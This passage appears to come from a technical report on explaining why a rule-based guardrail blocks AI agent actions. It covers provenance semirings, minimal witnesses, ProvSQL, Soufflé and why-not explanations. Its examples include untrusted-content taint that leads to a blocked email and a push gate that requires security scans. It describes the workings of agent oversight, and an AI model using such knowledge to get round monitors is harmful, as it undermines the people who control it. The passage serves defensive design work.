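These calculations count a fact every time a derivation uses it, which isn't always right. Suppose the vendor email also depends on the customer complaint, which is 700 tokens long, and we give both of the complaint's labels a weight of 700. The shortest source of taint is the web page, at 300 tokens, and the shortest source of secret data is the complaint, at 700, so the min-plus calculation gives 1,000. But the complaint is both untrusted and sensitive, so a reviewer could confirm the block by reading only those 700 tokens. The calculation misses this because it counts the complaint twice, for a total of 1,400.

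The same problem affects confidence. If the recording software is 80% sure of the edge from the complaint to the email, the term d² contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, although only one edge is uncertain. Counting an edge twice makes sense when each use adds a separate charge, such as a fee for every database query. For measuring how much there is to read, it is better to find the minimal sets of events first and then add up the tokens in each set. Here the sets are the complaint alone (700 tokens), the vendor document with the payroll file (4,900 tokens), and the web page with the payroll file (1,200 tokens).

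### From polynomials to minimal witnesses

Minimal witnesses come from a law called absorption:

p + p·q = p.

If p is enough for the denial, an alternative that needs both p and q adds nothing. This absorption law follows from 1 + q = 1, because p + p·q = p·(1 + q) = p·1 = p. It holds for nonnegative costs, since adding a cost to an explanation never lowers its total. It also holds for confidences between 0 and 1, because multiplying by another confidence never increases the product.

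Absorption alone doesn't always leave just the minimal witnesses, because exponents can prevent one term from dividing another. In the polynomial w·g² + 2·w·g·h·k + w·h²·k², no term divides another, so absorption only merges the two identical copies of the middle term. Adding the law a·a = a drops the exponents, and the terms become w·g, w·g·h·k and w·h·k. The first term now divides the middle one, so absorption removes the middle one. The result, w·g + w·h·k, contains the six-fact and seven-fact minimal witnesses found in the previous section. Tannen treats the two cases as different semirings. Absorptive polynomials keep their exponents, while positive Boolean expressions, which use only "and" and "or", drop them and contain exactly the minimal witnesses.

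The same laws also handle the translation from facts to events, after which the previous section had to check minimality again. Take the record with the complaint, r5, and replace each label with its event and every other fact with 1. The denial becomes

(r1 + r2 + r5)·(r3 + r5).

Multiplying out gives six terms, including r1·r5 and r5². The rule a·a = a reduces r5² to r5, which absorbs the three other terms that contain it. This leaves r5 + r1·r3 + r2·r3, whose terms are the minimal sets of events. Dropping exponents is essential here too, because r5² doesn't absorb r1·r5.

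### How much detail each form keeps

Lineage, why-provenance and polynomials are all semiring annotations. *Containment of Conjunctive Queries on Annotated Relations* (Green, 2009) arranges them and two intermediate forms by how much detail they keep. The table shows each one for the record with the notes and the summary, where w again stands for the five facts that every derivation uses.

| Form | Annotation of Deny(a) | What it keeps |
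|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | w·g² + 2·w·g·h·k + w·h²·k² | every derivation and every repeated use of a fact |
| Polynomial without coefficients | w·g² + w·g·h·k + w·h²·k² | repeated use, but not the number of derivations |
| Polynomial without exponents | w·g + 2·w·g·h·k + w·h·k | the number of derivations for each set of facts |
| Why-provenance | w·g + w·g·h·k + w·h·k | the sets of facts that derivations use |
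| Minimal witnesses | w·g + w·h·k | the sets with no redundant fact |
| Lineage | {x, u1, s3, e1, e3, g, h, k} | the facts that some derivation uses |

The last three rows are sets, but the table writes two of them as sums for easier comparison. The polynomial without coefficients and the one without exponents can't be computed from each other, because each drops information that the other keeps. Similarly, lineage and minimal witnesses can both be computed from why-provenance but not from each other, because lineage doesn't distinguish alternative derivations and minimal witnesses omit facts that appear only in redundant ones.

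The form of provenance that a guardrail stores limits what can be computed from it later. According to Tannen, minimal witnesses are enough to compute clearance levels, because taking a maximum or minimum twice changes nothing. Costs and confidences that count every use of a fact also need the exponents. Counting derivations generally needs both exponents and coefficients, but the coefficients are enough when every fact has a count of 1.

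The full polynomial can therefore be used to answer the most questions. Unlike the minimal witnesses, however, it can change when a developer rewrites the rules, even if every verdict stays the same.

### ProvSQL

The ProvSQL extension adds semiring provenance to PostgreSQL, and *ProvSQL* (2025) covers its design and performance. *On the Impact of Provenance Semiring Theory* (Senellart, 2024) describes how the extension gives each input row a random identifier and rewrites each query so that the result includes an expression over these identifiers. Joins multiply the expressions of the rows they combine, and operations that merge duplicate rows add them. The user then chooses a semiring and supplies a table that maps the identifiers to values.

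If the four kinds of input fact are stored as tables, the following query finds blocked emails and their how-provenance. It covers only direct dependencies, as in the vendor email.

```sql
SELECT event, sr_how(provenance(), 'labels')
FROM (
  SELECT DISTINCT x.event
  FROM external_send x
  JOIN depends_on t      ON t.event = x.event
  JOIN untrusted_input u ON u.event = t.source
  JOIN depends_on c      ON c.event = x.event
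  JOIN sensitive_input s ON s.event = c.source
) AS denied;
```

The table `labels` maps the input rows to the names x, u1, d1 and so on. The query joins `depends_on` twice, once to find an untrusted source and once to find a sensitive one. `DISTINCT` merges the two ways of finding the email and adds their annotations. Without `DISTINCT`, SQL would return the email twice, each time with a single monomial.

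`sr_how` returns the expanded polynomial in a fixed format, so two expressions that are equal under the semiring laws produce the same text. ProvSQL's manual, *Semiring Evaluation*, suggests using this to check that two versions of a data-processing pipeline have the same provenance as well as the same output. A guardrail developer could test a rule change the same way on old records. `sr_why` returns the two five-fact sets, and `sr_which` returns the lineage of seven facts. Because `sr_why` doesn't apply absorption, its output for the record with the notes and the summary would include the redundant eight-fact set, which someone would still have to remove.

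Other functions perform the calculations above. `sr_counting` counts derivations, `sr_tropical` finds the lowest cost, `sr_viterbi` finds the highest confidence, and `sr_minmax` works with any ordered list of clearance levels. A separate function computes the probability that at least one derivation holds, which would be 0.912 for the vendor email. Version 1.13.0, released in October 2026, added `sr_best_path`. According to ProvSQL's *Changelog* (2026), it returns the lowest cost and one derivation with that cost, so a reviewer would get the web page and the payroll file along with the figure of 1,200.

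ProvSQL also rejects calculations that an annotation can't support. To compute probabilities faster, it sometimes simplifies an expression in ways that are valid only for Boolean logic. If a user then asks for a count, a cost or the why-provenance, ProvSQL reports an error, because the simplified expression no longer contains the necessary detail. According to the developer guide, also titled *Semiring Evaluation*, ProvSQL's developers have used the proof-checking language Lean to prove the semiring laws for most of the built-in calculations. Those proofs cover the mathematical definitions, which the C++ code that runs in the database implements separately.

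Emails drafted from notes or summaries need a recursive query. ProvSQL 1.13.0 tracks recursive queries, even on data with cycles, although Senellart thought in 2024 that support for recursion was unlikely in the near future. If ProvSQL has no method for the chosen semiring, it does not perform the evaluation and reports why.

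## How hard is the explanation to compute, and how do engines do it?

A guardrail can block an action once it establishes that some derivation of Deny(a) exists, but an explanation has to present particular derivations. Recursive rules can produce an enormous number of them, or infinitely many if the data contains a cycle. The amount of computation therefore depends mostly on how many explanations the reader wants. Finding one minimal witness takes little computation, but listing all minimal witnesses can be impossible in practice.

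### Cycles and infinite sums

An event graph normally has no cycles, but one can appear if the recording software treats a file as the same item even after the agent changes it. Suppose a memory file m contains untrusted text. The agent reads m, writes a message p and saves p back to m. The record then contains DependsOn(p, m), labelled b, and DependsOn(m, p), labelled c. If u stands for UntrustedInput(m), the taint rules give one equation for each derived fact.

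```
Tainted(m) = u + c·Tainted(p)
Tainted(p) = b·Tainted(m)
```

Substituting the equations into each other again and again gives, for Tainted(m),

u + u·b·c + u·b²·c² + u·b³·c³ + …

Each successive term comes from a proof tree that goes around the loop one more time. An expression like this, which may have infinitely many terms, is called a formal power series. The two equations describe the whole series in finite form. *A Practical Dynamic Programming Approach to Datalog Provenance Computation* (2021) describes the provenance of any Datalog program as a system of equations like this.

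The number of derivations has no limit, so ordinary counting can't give this series a value. Green and colleagues therefore added infinity to the natural numbers, but Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* that an infinite count is of little use to a reader. Absorption solves this problem because every later term contains u as a factor, so u absorbs them all and Tainted(m) equals u. The lowest reading effort is finite for the same reason, since going round the loop never makes an explanation easier to read.

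Recording software can also avoid the cycle by giving each saved version of the file its own node. The message then depends on the old version, and the new version depends on the message.

### Too many paths without a cycle

Without cycles, every fact has finitely many proof trees, but there can still be too many to list. The earlier example with ten messages between the vendor document and the email had 1,024 taint paths. If each of n events depends on all earlier ones, there are 2ⁿ⁻² paths from the first to the last, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for n = 50.

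If the first event is an untrusted document, the second is a sensitive file, and the last is an email to an outside address, the taint can reach the email by 2⁴⁸ routes and the secret can reach it by 2⁴⁷. Each derivation of the denial pairs one taint route with one secret route, so there are 2⁹⁵ derivations, or about 4 × 10²⁸.

Deciding whether to block the email takes very little work. The record holds 1,225 edges and three other input facts. The rules derive 50 Tainted facts, 49 HasSecret facts and one Deny fact, and there are 2,404 ways to apply a rule to the facts in this record. The huge number of derivations comes from the different ways to combine these 2,404 steps, and the engine doesn't have to go through those combinations to reach a verdict.

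### Restricting the proof trees

One response is to consider fewer proof trees. Besides unambiguous trees, which derive a fact in the same way wherever it occurs, two other kinds are common:

- A non-recursive proof tree never uses a fact to derive itself, so no fact appears twice on the same branch.
- A minimal-depth proof tree has the smallest depth of all proof trees for the result.

Ruling out recursive trees makes the number of trees finite. In the memory-file example, it leaves only the tree for Tainted(m) that uses u directly. But it still allows some odd explanations, as Calautti and colleagues show with the accessibility rules from their network problem. In their example, nodes a and b are both sources, node c is accessible from either, and the rule for d requires c twice. A proof tree can derive one copy of A(c) from a and the other from b. This tree is non-recursive and has minimal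 depth, yet its leaves include all five facts in the database. Requiring an unambiguous tree leaves two explanations of three facts each, one through a and one through b.

For the email rules on an acyclic event graph, only the minimal-depth restriction excludes any derivations. Each taint or secret rule has just one recursive condition, so taint and secret each follow a single path, and no derived fact appears twice in a tree. All 2⁹⁵ derivations are therefore non-recursive and unambiguous. Requiring minimal depth leaves only one, in which the email depends directly on both the document and the file.

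Minimal depth can also discard useful explanations and change the result of a calculation. In the record with the notes and the summary, it keeps the six-fact witness and drops the seven-fact one, which is also minimal. Suppose the vendor email depended on the 300-token web page only through a set of notes, but still depended directly on the 4,000-token vendor document. The explanation that requires reading the fewest tokens would still use the web page and the 900-token payroll file, for a total of 1,200. A calculation restricted to minimal-depth trees would miss it and report 4,900.

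Bourgaux and colleagues examine this kind of disagreement more generally. Datalog has three standard definitions, based on models of the rules, on the fixed point and on proof trees. All three derive the same facts, but their natural extensions to annotated facts do not always produce the same annotations. Restricting the proof trees is one way to avoid infinite sums, and some model-based definitions avoid them without using trees. Someone who compares counts or other annotations from two engines therefore has to know which definition each engine uses.

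### Checking whether a set is an explanation

Calautti and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a given set of input facts belongs to the why-provenance of a result. They measured data complexity, which is how the work grows with the data when the rules stay fixed. This suits a guardrail because its rules rarely change, while its records grow with every event.

With recursive rules, the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. This holds even for linear recursion, where each rule has at most one condition that is itself derived by a rule. By contrast, an engine can always evaluate a fixed set of Datalog rules in polynomial time.

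The problem is hard because a single proof tree must use every fact in the set and no others. Checking that the facts are enough to derive the result is easy, but using all of them resembles the Hamiltonian cycle problem, an NP-complete problem of finding a route through a network that visits every node once. Calautti and colleagues use that problem to prove hardness for unambiguous trees. For arbitrary trees they use 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions.

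They also had to show that a solution is short enough to check, since a proof tree can be exponentially large. They first shorten the tree. If a fact occurs on one branch more times than there are input facts, two of its occurrences must rest on the same set of leaves, so the part of the branch between them can be cut out. They then limit how many different derivations of each fact the tree contains and merge identical parts, which produces a graph of polynomial size with the same leaves as the original tree.

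If the rules are not recursive, the problem is in AC⁰, a class of very easy problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Such rules allow only finitely many shapes of proof tree, whatever the data, so one fixed query can try each shape and check that it uses every fact in the set.

NP-completeness means that checking is hard for some sets of recursive rules, but it can be easier for others. For the email rules on an acyclic event graph, a proof tree consists of one taint path, one secret path, the labels, and the external send. Checking a set then means deciding whether two such paths can cover exactly the edges it contains, which a standard network-flow calculation can do in polynomial time. There may be no such shortcut for rules with several recursive conditions or for event graphs with cycles.

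### Finding one minimal witness

Even so, a minimal witness is not hard to find. Checking whether a witness is minimal takes one ordinary rule evaluation per fact, and a simple procedure uses the same test to shrink the full record to a minimal witness.

```
W = all input facts
for each input fact f, in some chosen order:
    if the rules still derive Deny(a) from W without f:
        remove f from W
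return W
```

The procedure removes a fact only if the denial still holds without it, so the final set is a witness. Each remaining fact was necessary when the procedure tested it. If the rule has no negation, later deletions can't make that fact unnecessary, so the final set is also minimal.

Here is the procedure applied to the seven facts of the vendor email, in two orders that differ only in whether u1 or u2 comes first.

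| Test | First order | Outcome | Second order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | keep | x | keep |
| 2 | u1 | remove | u2 | remove |
| 3 | u2 | keep | u1 | keep |
| 4 | s3 | keep | s3 | keep |
| 5 | d1 | remove | d1 | keep |
| 6 | d2 | keep | d2 | remove |
| 7 | d3 | keep | d3 | keep |
| Result | {x, u2, s3, d2, d3} | web page | {x, u1, s3, d1, d3} | vendor document |

In the first order, the denial still holds after u1 is removed because the route through the web page remains. Then u2 and d2 are necessary, and d1 is unnecessary because nothing untrusted lies behind it. The second order removes the web page's label instead and ends with the vendor document. Both results are correct, so something as arbitrary as the order of rows in a log could decide which source the user hears about.

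A guardrail can choose the order in which it tests facts. A fact tested early is kept only if every witness among the remaining facts includes it, so the facts that would make the best explanation should come last. If the classifier is only 60% confident that the web page is untrusted but 90% confident that the vendor document is, testing u2 before u1 produces the better-supported explanation. However, the procedure may not find the smallest witness. In the record with the notes and the summary, testing the direct edge from the notes to the email before the edges around the summary removes the direct edge and leaves the seven-fact witness.

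For the run with 50 events, the procedure makes 1,228 tests, one for each input fact. Each test applies at most 2,404 rule instances, so the total is under three million applications, which a computer can handle easily. Testing facts in groups reduces the work further. If the denial still holds without 600 of the facts, one test removes them all. The guardrail can also start from the leaves of any one proof tree instead of the full record. The minimal-depth tree for this run has five leaves, so five tests would be enough.

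The same procedure can remove events instead of facts. To test an event, the guardrail removes its labels and leaves the edges in place. For the record with the customer complaint, r5, if the guardrail tests the vendor document, the web page, the payroll file and the complaint in that order, it removes the first three and leaves {r5}. If it tests the complaint first, it leaves the web page and the payroll file. Either order produces a minimal set of events directly, which avoids the redundant events that translating facts into events could introduce.

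### Circuits

Deletion gives one explanation and discards the alternatives. An engine that needs to keep every derivation can store a circuit, an expression in which each shared part appears only once. *Evaluating Datalog over Semirings* (2024) defines a circuit as a graph without cycles. Its inputs are the annotations of the input facts, and every other node, called a gate, adds or multiplies two earlier values.

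For the 50-event run, the circuit builds the annotation of Tainted for each event in order, reusing the values computed for earlier events. The whole denial needs 4,707 gates, while its expanded polynomial represents 2⁹⁵ derivations. Setting every input to 1 and evaluating the gates as ordinary sums and products counts these derivations in 4,707 arithmetic operations, and other semirings need the same number of operations. *Evaluating Datalog over Semirings* proves that, in general, once an engine has replaced the variables in non-recursive rules with actual values, a circuit exists whose size is proportional to the size of the resulting rules. An acyclic event graph meets this condition because the recursive email rules become a finite set of steps that never loop back.

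Handling cycles requires an additional assumption, which is that the semiring has absorption. According to *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025), earlier work showed that polynomial-size circuits can represent the provenance of every Datalog program in such semirings. In the memory-file example, absorption discards derivations that go round the loop, so the circuit can be finite.

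*Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* also examines when a formula can be equally compact. A formula is a single-line expression that must repeat a part each time that part is used. Queries without recursion always have formulas of polynomial size, but some recursive programs may need much larger ones. If a log stores provenance as plain text, the factored expression for the vendor email fits on one line, but a long run may need a format that lets one part refer to another.

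A small circuit can quickly compute the lowest cost, the highest confidence or the required clearance, but listing the minimal witnesses still means expanding the circuit, so the explanation can still be long. Daniel Deutch and colleagues introduced circuits for Datalog provenance in 2014, with a method for building them during evaluation. In *Debugging Large-scale Datalog* (2020), Zhao, Subotić and Scholz object that this work gives people no way to explore the result and has no practical implementation.

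### Height annotations in Soufflé

Zhao and colleagues store much less. They extended Soufflé, an open-source Datalog engine that companies and researchers use to analyse large programs, to store two numbers with each derived fact. One identifies the rule that produced the fact, and the other is the height of the fact's shortest proof tree. Input facts have height 0, and a derived fact's height is one more than the greatest height among the facts its rule used. If the engine later finds a shorter proof tree, it replaces both numbers.

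In the vendor email, the taint of the vendor document, the taint of the web page and the secret of the payroll file all have height 1. Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a) have height 2, and Deny(a) has height 3. To explain the denial, Soufflé works backwards:

1. It looks up the rule recorded for Deny(a) and searches for facts that satisfy its conditions and have a height below 3. It finds x, Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a).
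2. For Tainted(a) it searches for an edge from the email to a tainted event with a height below 2. Both the vendor document and the web page qualify, and it stops at the first one it finds.
3. It continues in the same way until only input facts remain.

The heights fall at every step, so the search can't go round a cycle. But the resulting tree doesn't show that Soufflé left out another source.

The leaves of the tree are always a witness, but not always a minimal one. Suppose the agent writes notes from the vendor document and the payroll file, then writes two messages from the notes, and the email depends on both messages. The two routes from the notes to the email are equally long, so the search may trace the taint through one message and the secret through the other. The tree then has nine input facts at its leaves, although seven would be enough. Running the deletion procedure on them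 removes the extra facts.

Zhao and colleagues measured the overhead of annotations on two demanding programs, using eight threads. Doop works out which objects the variables in a Java program can refer to. It has about 850 rules and derived up to 26 million facts in their tests. Ddisasm turns executable files back into assembly code. It has 1,020 rules and derived up to 285 million facts. The table compares evaluation with and without annotations.

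| Program | Running time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Doop, simpler analysis | 1.24× | 1.44× |
| Doop, more precise analysis | 1.31× | 1.46× |
| Ddisasm | 1.39× | 2.60× |

Their summary figures are 1.31 times the running time and 1.76 times the memory. Ddisasm needs much more memory because the backward search requires extra indexes, and one of its tables went from three indexes to nine. The worst single case took 2.20 times as long and used 3.37 times the memory. Storing every fact's immediate derivation in full would have used far more memory. In an earlier experiment with only 2,000 facts, that approach used up to 100 times the memory.

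Building the explanation took less than a millisecond per proof tree node on average. The size of the trees was a bigger problem, since some had heights above 300 and the number of nodes grew exponentially with height. Soufflé therefore shows a few levels at a time and lets the user choose which branch to open. *Programming with High-Level Abstractions* (2024) still presents these annotations as Soufflé's debugging support for developers of program analysers. A proof tree for the email rules grows much more slowly, because each additional event on a path adds only a few nodes. A developer could read the whole tree even for a long chain of rewritten messages.

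### Keeping the best few derivations

Top-k selection keeps a chosen number of derivations, k, that rank highest by some measure. Zhao and colleagues describe a version by Deutch, Gilad and Moskovitch in which the user first specifies a pattern that the derivations should match. The method then rewrites the rules so that an ordinary engine records matching derivations as it runs.

Zhao and colleagues implemented this version and compared it with their own on Doop. Running time and memory differed by at most 2%. The rewritten rules work only for the question chosen beforehand, while the height annotations can be used to explain any derived fact after a single evaluation. Guardrail designers know in advance that people will ask about Deny, so choosing the question early is less of a drawback than in debugging, where any fact may turn out to be suspicious.

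With k = 2, the explanation of the vendor email would include both the vendor document and the web page. In the 50-event run, larger values of k would add little. Every derivation starts from the same document and file, so the ten shortest would differ only in their intermediate messages.

### Listing explanations with a SAT solver

Calautti and colleagues developed a method that uses a SAT solver to produce the members of the why-provenance one at a time, for unambiguous proof trees. A SAT solver is a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. These solvers are often fast in practice, even though the general problem is NP-complete.

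The method first computes the downward closure of the result, which contains every fact and rule application that could take part in deriving it. For the vendor email, the closure is the whole evaluation, which has thirteen facts. It would not include an edge to the public price list.

The method then turns the closure into a formula whose variables indicate which facts and steps to include. The formula requires that the result is present, every derived fact has one complete derivation, every included fact helps derive the result, and the derivation contains no cycle. Each solution describes an unambiguous derivation, and the input facts in it form one explanation.

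To get the next explanation, the method adds a condition that rules out the set it just found. Suppose the first answer, for the vendor email, is {x, u1, d1, s3, d3}. The new condition requires the next answer to omit at least one of these five facts or include u2 or d2. The solver then finds the set with the web page. After the method rules out that set too, the formula has no more solutions, so the list is complete.

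This condition excludes only the exact set, so redundant explanations still appear, such as the eight-fact set for the record with the notes and the summary. To return only minimal witnesses, a guardrail could shrink each answer with the deletion procedure, then exclude every set that contains the shrunken set. It would eventually find every minimal witness without repeating any.

Calautti and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of data and reported detailed results for Andersen's analysis, which finds the variables that each pointer in a program may point to. Its four rules include non-linear recursion. The five databases ranged from 68,000 to 6.8 million facts, and the researchers explained five randomly chosen results from each on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. Building the closure and the formula took seconds for databases of up to 680,000 facts and between half a minute and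 a minute for the two larger ones. The closure took almost all of that time. The researchers then listed up to 10,000 explanations per result, stopping after five minutes. Most explanations appeared less than a millisecond after the previous one, and the median delay was measured in microseconds.

These databases are large compared with an agent's record. Even a run of 500 events, each depending on all earlier ones, has only 124,750 edges. Such a record is unusually dense, though, and the part of the formula that excludes cycles grows with the density of the closure. That part is unnecessary when the event graph has no cycles.

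Even with a delay of one microsecond between paths, listing all 2.8 × 10¹⁴ taint paths in the 50-event run would take almost nine years, so a complete list is impractical.

### Choosing explanations that differ

In their 2026 paper on diverse explanations, Calautti and colleagues still describe SAT-based listing as the state of the art for computing why-provenance on demand. They prove that choosing the k most diverse explanations is NP-hard even for a single fixed rule, so recursion is not the only source of difficulty. If a result has N explanations, the number of ways to select k of them grows rapidly with N and k.

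They express the problem as an integer linear program, which maximises a sum under numerical constraints, and solve it with Gurobi, a commercial solver. Their tests used databases of up to 44 million facts, 100 randomly chosen results for each, values of k from 1 to 5 and a ten-minute limit. For k up to 3, most selections took seconds and some took minutes. As k rose above 3, more selections timed out on the harder datasets.

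An approximate version is much faster. It guarantees at least half of the maximum total difference, and in the tests it usually came close to the maximum. Most runs finished in well under a second, even for larger k. A guardrail could use it to show a user three clearly different reasons for a block without a noticeable wait.

Many results have too few explanations to need a selection. Of the 100 sampled results in a network of Bitcoin transactions, only six had five or more explanations. In a network of Facebook contacts the number was 68, and in a medical ontology most results had one. A guardrail could therefore request a few explanations first and run the selection only if the list is long.

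### Computing the explanation after the verdict

Most candidate actions pass the guardrail and need no explanation, so the guardrail can return its verdict first and compute an explanation only after a block. This suits a guardrail such as FORGE, whose Soufflé-based engine reaches a decision in under a millisecond.

Suppose annotations make each evaluation take 1.31 times as long, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Recording them every time adds the equivalent of 0.31 evaluations per action. Rerunning the rules with annotations only after a block adds 1.31 evaluations per blocked action and nothing for the others. By this rough calculation, rerunning takes less time overall unless the guardrail blocks more than about 24% of all actions.

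Delaying the explanation doesn't weaken protection, because the blocked action stays blocked in the meantime. But the agent may need the explanation to choose its next step, so the guardrail could return the name of the rule immediately and add one minimal witness as soon as the deletion procedure finishes. A complete or diverse list of witnesses can wait until a developer opens the case.

The explanation also has to use the same facts and rules as the verdict. Later events don't matter under the email rules, since the email can't depend on them, but labels can change. If someone removes the payroll file from the list of sensitive files an hour after the block, evaluating the rules on the current data no longer derives the denial, so it can't explain the block. The guardrail has to save the input facts, or a way to restore them, along with the version of the rules that produced the block.

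## How can a block be explained when it fired because something was missing?

Deleting facts one at a time finds a minimal witness only if the rules draw conclusions solely from facts that are present. Many rules for agents work the other way and block an action because an approval, a confirmation or a check is absent. Palumbo and colleagues give this example:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
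```

The condition `not HasApproval(a)` holds when the engine can't derive `HasApproval(a)`. Datalog treats every fact it can't derive as false, a convention known as the closed-world assumption. The condition therefore holds both when nobody gave approval and when the recording software lost the approval.

Suppose the agent asks to change a supplier's bank details, which is a protected call, and nobody has approved it. The rules derive the denial from a single recorded fact, ProtectedAPICall(a). With positive rules, that fact would also be a witness in every larger record, but here adding HasApproval(a) removes the denial. A sufficient set must therefore list both the facts that are present and the facts that are absent. For this block, ProtectedAPICall(a) is present and HasApproval(a) is absent, and any record that matches both leads to a denial.

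Proof trees have the same gap, because the denial's tree would need a leaf for the missing approval and the record contains nothing to put there.

### A push gate with one unchecked edit

One of FORGE's policies stops a coding agent from publishing its work with `git push` until security scanners have checked every recent edit. The full policy requires up to three kinds of scan. The rules below simplify the part about static analysis, which searches code for vulnerabilities without running it.

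```
Covered(e)   :- RecentEdit(e), PassedScan(s), DependsOn(s, e).
Uncovered(e) :- RecentEdit(e), not Covered(e).
Deny(a)      :- IsPush(a), Uncovered(e).
```

In these rules DependsOn includes indirect dependence. A scan depends only on events before it, so it can't cover a later edit.

Suppose the agent makes edits e1 and e2, runs a scan s that passes, makes a third edit e3 and then requests the push a. The engine derives Covered(e1) and Covered(e2). It can't derive Covered(e3), because the only passing scan came before e3, so it derives Uncovered(e3) and then Deny(a). The explanation consists of the push, the edit e3 and the absence of a passing scan after e3, and it leaves out e1, e2 and s.

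The deletion procedure from the previous section can get this wrong. If it tests the scan first, it removes it, because the denial still holds without it. Now nothing covers e1 or e2 either. The procedure can then remove e3 and e2 in turn, because e1 is enough for a denial. It ends with the push and e1, although e1 had passed its scan. The rules do derive a denial from those two facts, but only because the procedure deleted the evidence that e1 was safe.

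A guardrail can avoid this by first evaluating Covered on the full record and storing each relevant absence as if it were an input fact, here NotCovered(e3). The remaining rules are then positive, and deletion correctly returns IsPush(a), RecentEdit(e3) and NotCovered(e3).

The two stages are possible because FORGE's rules use stratified negation. The rules fall into layers, and a rule may negate a predicate only if the engine has finished computing it in a lower layer. Covered belongs to the first layer, and Uncovered and Deny belong to the second. Stratification forbids a pair of rules such as these:

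```
Allow(a) :- not Deny(a).
Deny(a)  :- not Allow(a).
```

An explanation of either verdict would lead to the other and then back to itself. With layers, an explanation moves down at least one layer each time it passes through a "not", so the rules alone limit how many times it can switch between presence and absence, however long the run. The number of events to examine at each switch can still grow with the record.

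### Listing the conditions that failed

The fact NotCovered(e3) leaves open why the rules failed to derive Covered(e3), which why-not provenance can explain. *PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018) describes a system that explains a missing fact by listing every possible derivation of it and the conditions that failed in each one. Asking why a fact is missing is the same as asking why its negation holds, so the system can handle both present and missing facts with one method.

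Their example is a table of train connections between four cities, with a rule that finds pairs of cities connected by exactly one change and no direct train. Seattle and New York are not such a pair. The explanation has four failed derivations, one for each city where the passenger might change trains. The derivation through Washington fails because there is no train from Seattle to Washington and none from Washington to New York. The explanation doesn't include the lack of a direct train from Seattle to New York, because the rule requires that there be none.

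Showing that a fact is absent reverses the roles of "and" and "or". A fact is present if all the conditions of any one derivation hold, so showing that it is absent means finding at least one failed condition in every possible derivation.

In the push gate, the scan s is the only candidate for covering e3. It passed, so PassedScan(s) holds, and the failed condition is DependsOn(s, e3). The explanation is different if a scan ran after e3 and found a problem. Palumbo and colleagues describe a run in which the agent wrote a search function open to SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in user input. The gate blocked the push, the agent ran the scan, and the scan reported the vulnerability. If the agent had then tried to push again without changing the code, the failed condition would have been PassedScan, because a scan now depended on the edit but hadn't passed. "No passing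 scan after e3" is true in both situations, so it doesn't tell the reader whether the agent needs to run a scan or repair the code.

The list of failed derivations depends on which values the variables may take. If s can stand for any event, a run of 500 events produces 500 failed attempts to cover e3, most of which fail because the event isn't a scan. Lee and colleagues let the user set a domain for each column of a table, which limits the values that can appear in the explanation. In the train example, this prevents a ticket price from appearing as a place to change trains. Limiting s to scan results would leave one failed attempt in the push gate.

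PUG supports negation but not recursion or aggregation, so it couldn't directly explain a rule that searches an action's history for an approval any number of steps back. If the event graph has no cycles, a guardrail could follow the edges itself and report that no event in the history is an approval, which is easier to read than a separate failure for each event. The later paper *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance* (2020) addresses the size of explanations more generally. It uses the same model of failed derivations and lets a user ask about all missing answers that match a pattern.

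### Finding facts that would change the verdict

Another form of why-not explanation gives the changes to the data that would make the missing result appear. Comer and Tannen (2026), in *The Complexity of Finding Missing Answer Repairs*, call such a set of insertions and deletions a repair and look for the smallest one. In one of their examples, a result needs two facts to be present and one to be absent, so a repair never needs more than three changes. For some values, the fact that must be absent is also one that must be present, so no repair exists.

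For any fixed set of rules that negate only input facts, an algorithm can find the smallest repair in polynomial time, even if the rules are recursive. Comer and Tannen prove this by showing that the rules, not the data, limit the size of the smallest repair, so the algorithm can try every repair up to that size.

Negating derived facts can remove the limit. Comer and Tannen give the example of a result that holds only when a table is empty, so a repair must delete every row. The push gate is similar because it opens only when every edit is covered. If 30 edits were unchecked, a passing scan after them would add 31 facts, one for the scan's result and 30 for its dependencies. All 31 facts come from a single scan, so counting events gives a better idea of the work involved.

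The smallest repair may also be useless. The table lists four changes to the record that would stop the rules from denying the push.

| Change to the record | Facts changed | Could someone legitimately make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete IsPush(a) | 1 | No, the agent did request a push |
| Delete RecentEdit(e3) | 1 | No, the edit did happen |
| Add DependsOn(s, e3) | 1 | No, the scan ran before the edit |
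| Add PassedScan(t) and DependsOn(t, e3) for a new scan t | 2 | Yes, if a new scan runs and passes |

The three smallest repairs all falsify the history. Only the last repair could still happen, but a search for the fewest changes would rank it behind the others. A guardrail should therefore limit the candidates to facts that someone could legitimately supply. Past events and the dependencies between them stay fixed, while the result of a future scan remains open.

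The candidates must also include events that don't exist yet. Comer and Tannen allow insertions with new values, whereas some earlier work limited insertions to values already in the database. Under that restriction, no repair could include the new scan t.

An agent can supply some missing facts itself, for example by running a scan, but it can't approve its own request. In another FORGE deployment, an outside client may receive data about an unreleased product only after a vice president has approved. The agent can't satisfy that rule by rewording its answer, so the explanation should name the missing approval and the person who can give it.

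### Abduction in access control

Access-control researchers approached the same problem through abduction, which means reasoning from a desired conclusion back to assumptions that would establish it. In *The Role of Abduction in Declarative Authorization Policies*, Becker and Nanz (2007) show how to add abduction to the ordinary evaluation of a policy. They propose using it to explain why a system denied access, among other uses.

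In abduction, a list of permitted assumptions serves the same purpose as the legitimate candidates above. For the change to the supplier's bank details, the list might include approvals by managers but not changes to who counts as a manager. The search would then return "an approval of this request by a manager" without having to identify the manager. Recursive rules can make such a search endless, because one hypothetical delegation of authority can depend on another. Becker and Nanz therefore also study conditions under which the search terminates.

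*Abductive Authorization Credential Gathering* (Becker, Mackay and Dillaway, 2009) applies abduction to requests that need credentials from several providers. Its algorithm works out which credentials are missing without contacting the providers, so the requester can then collect them all in one pass. This would help an agent whose call needs both a manager's approval and a security review. If the guardrail reported only the first missing item, the agent would get the approval, try again and be blocked because the review was missing.

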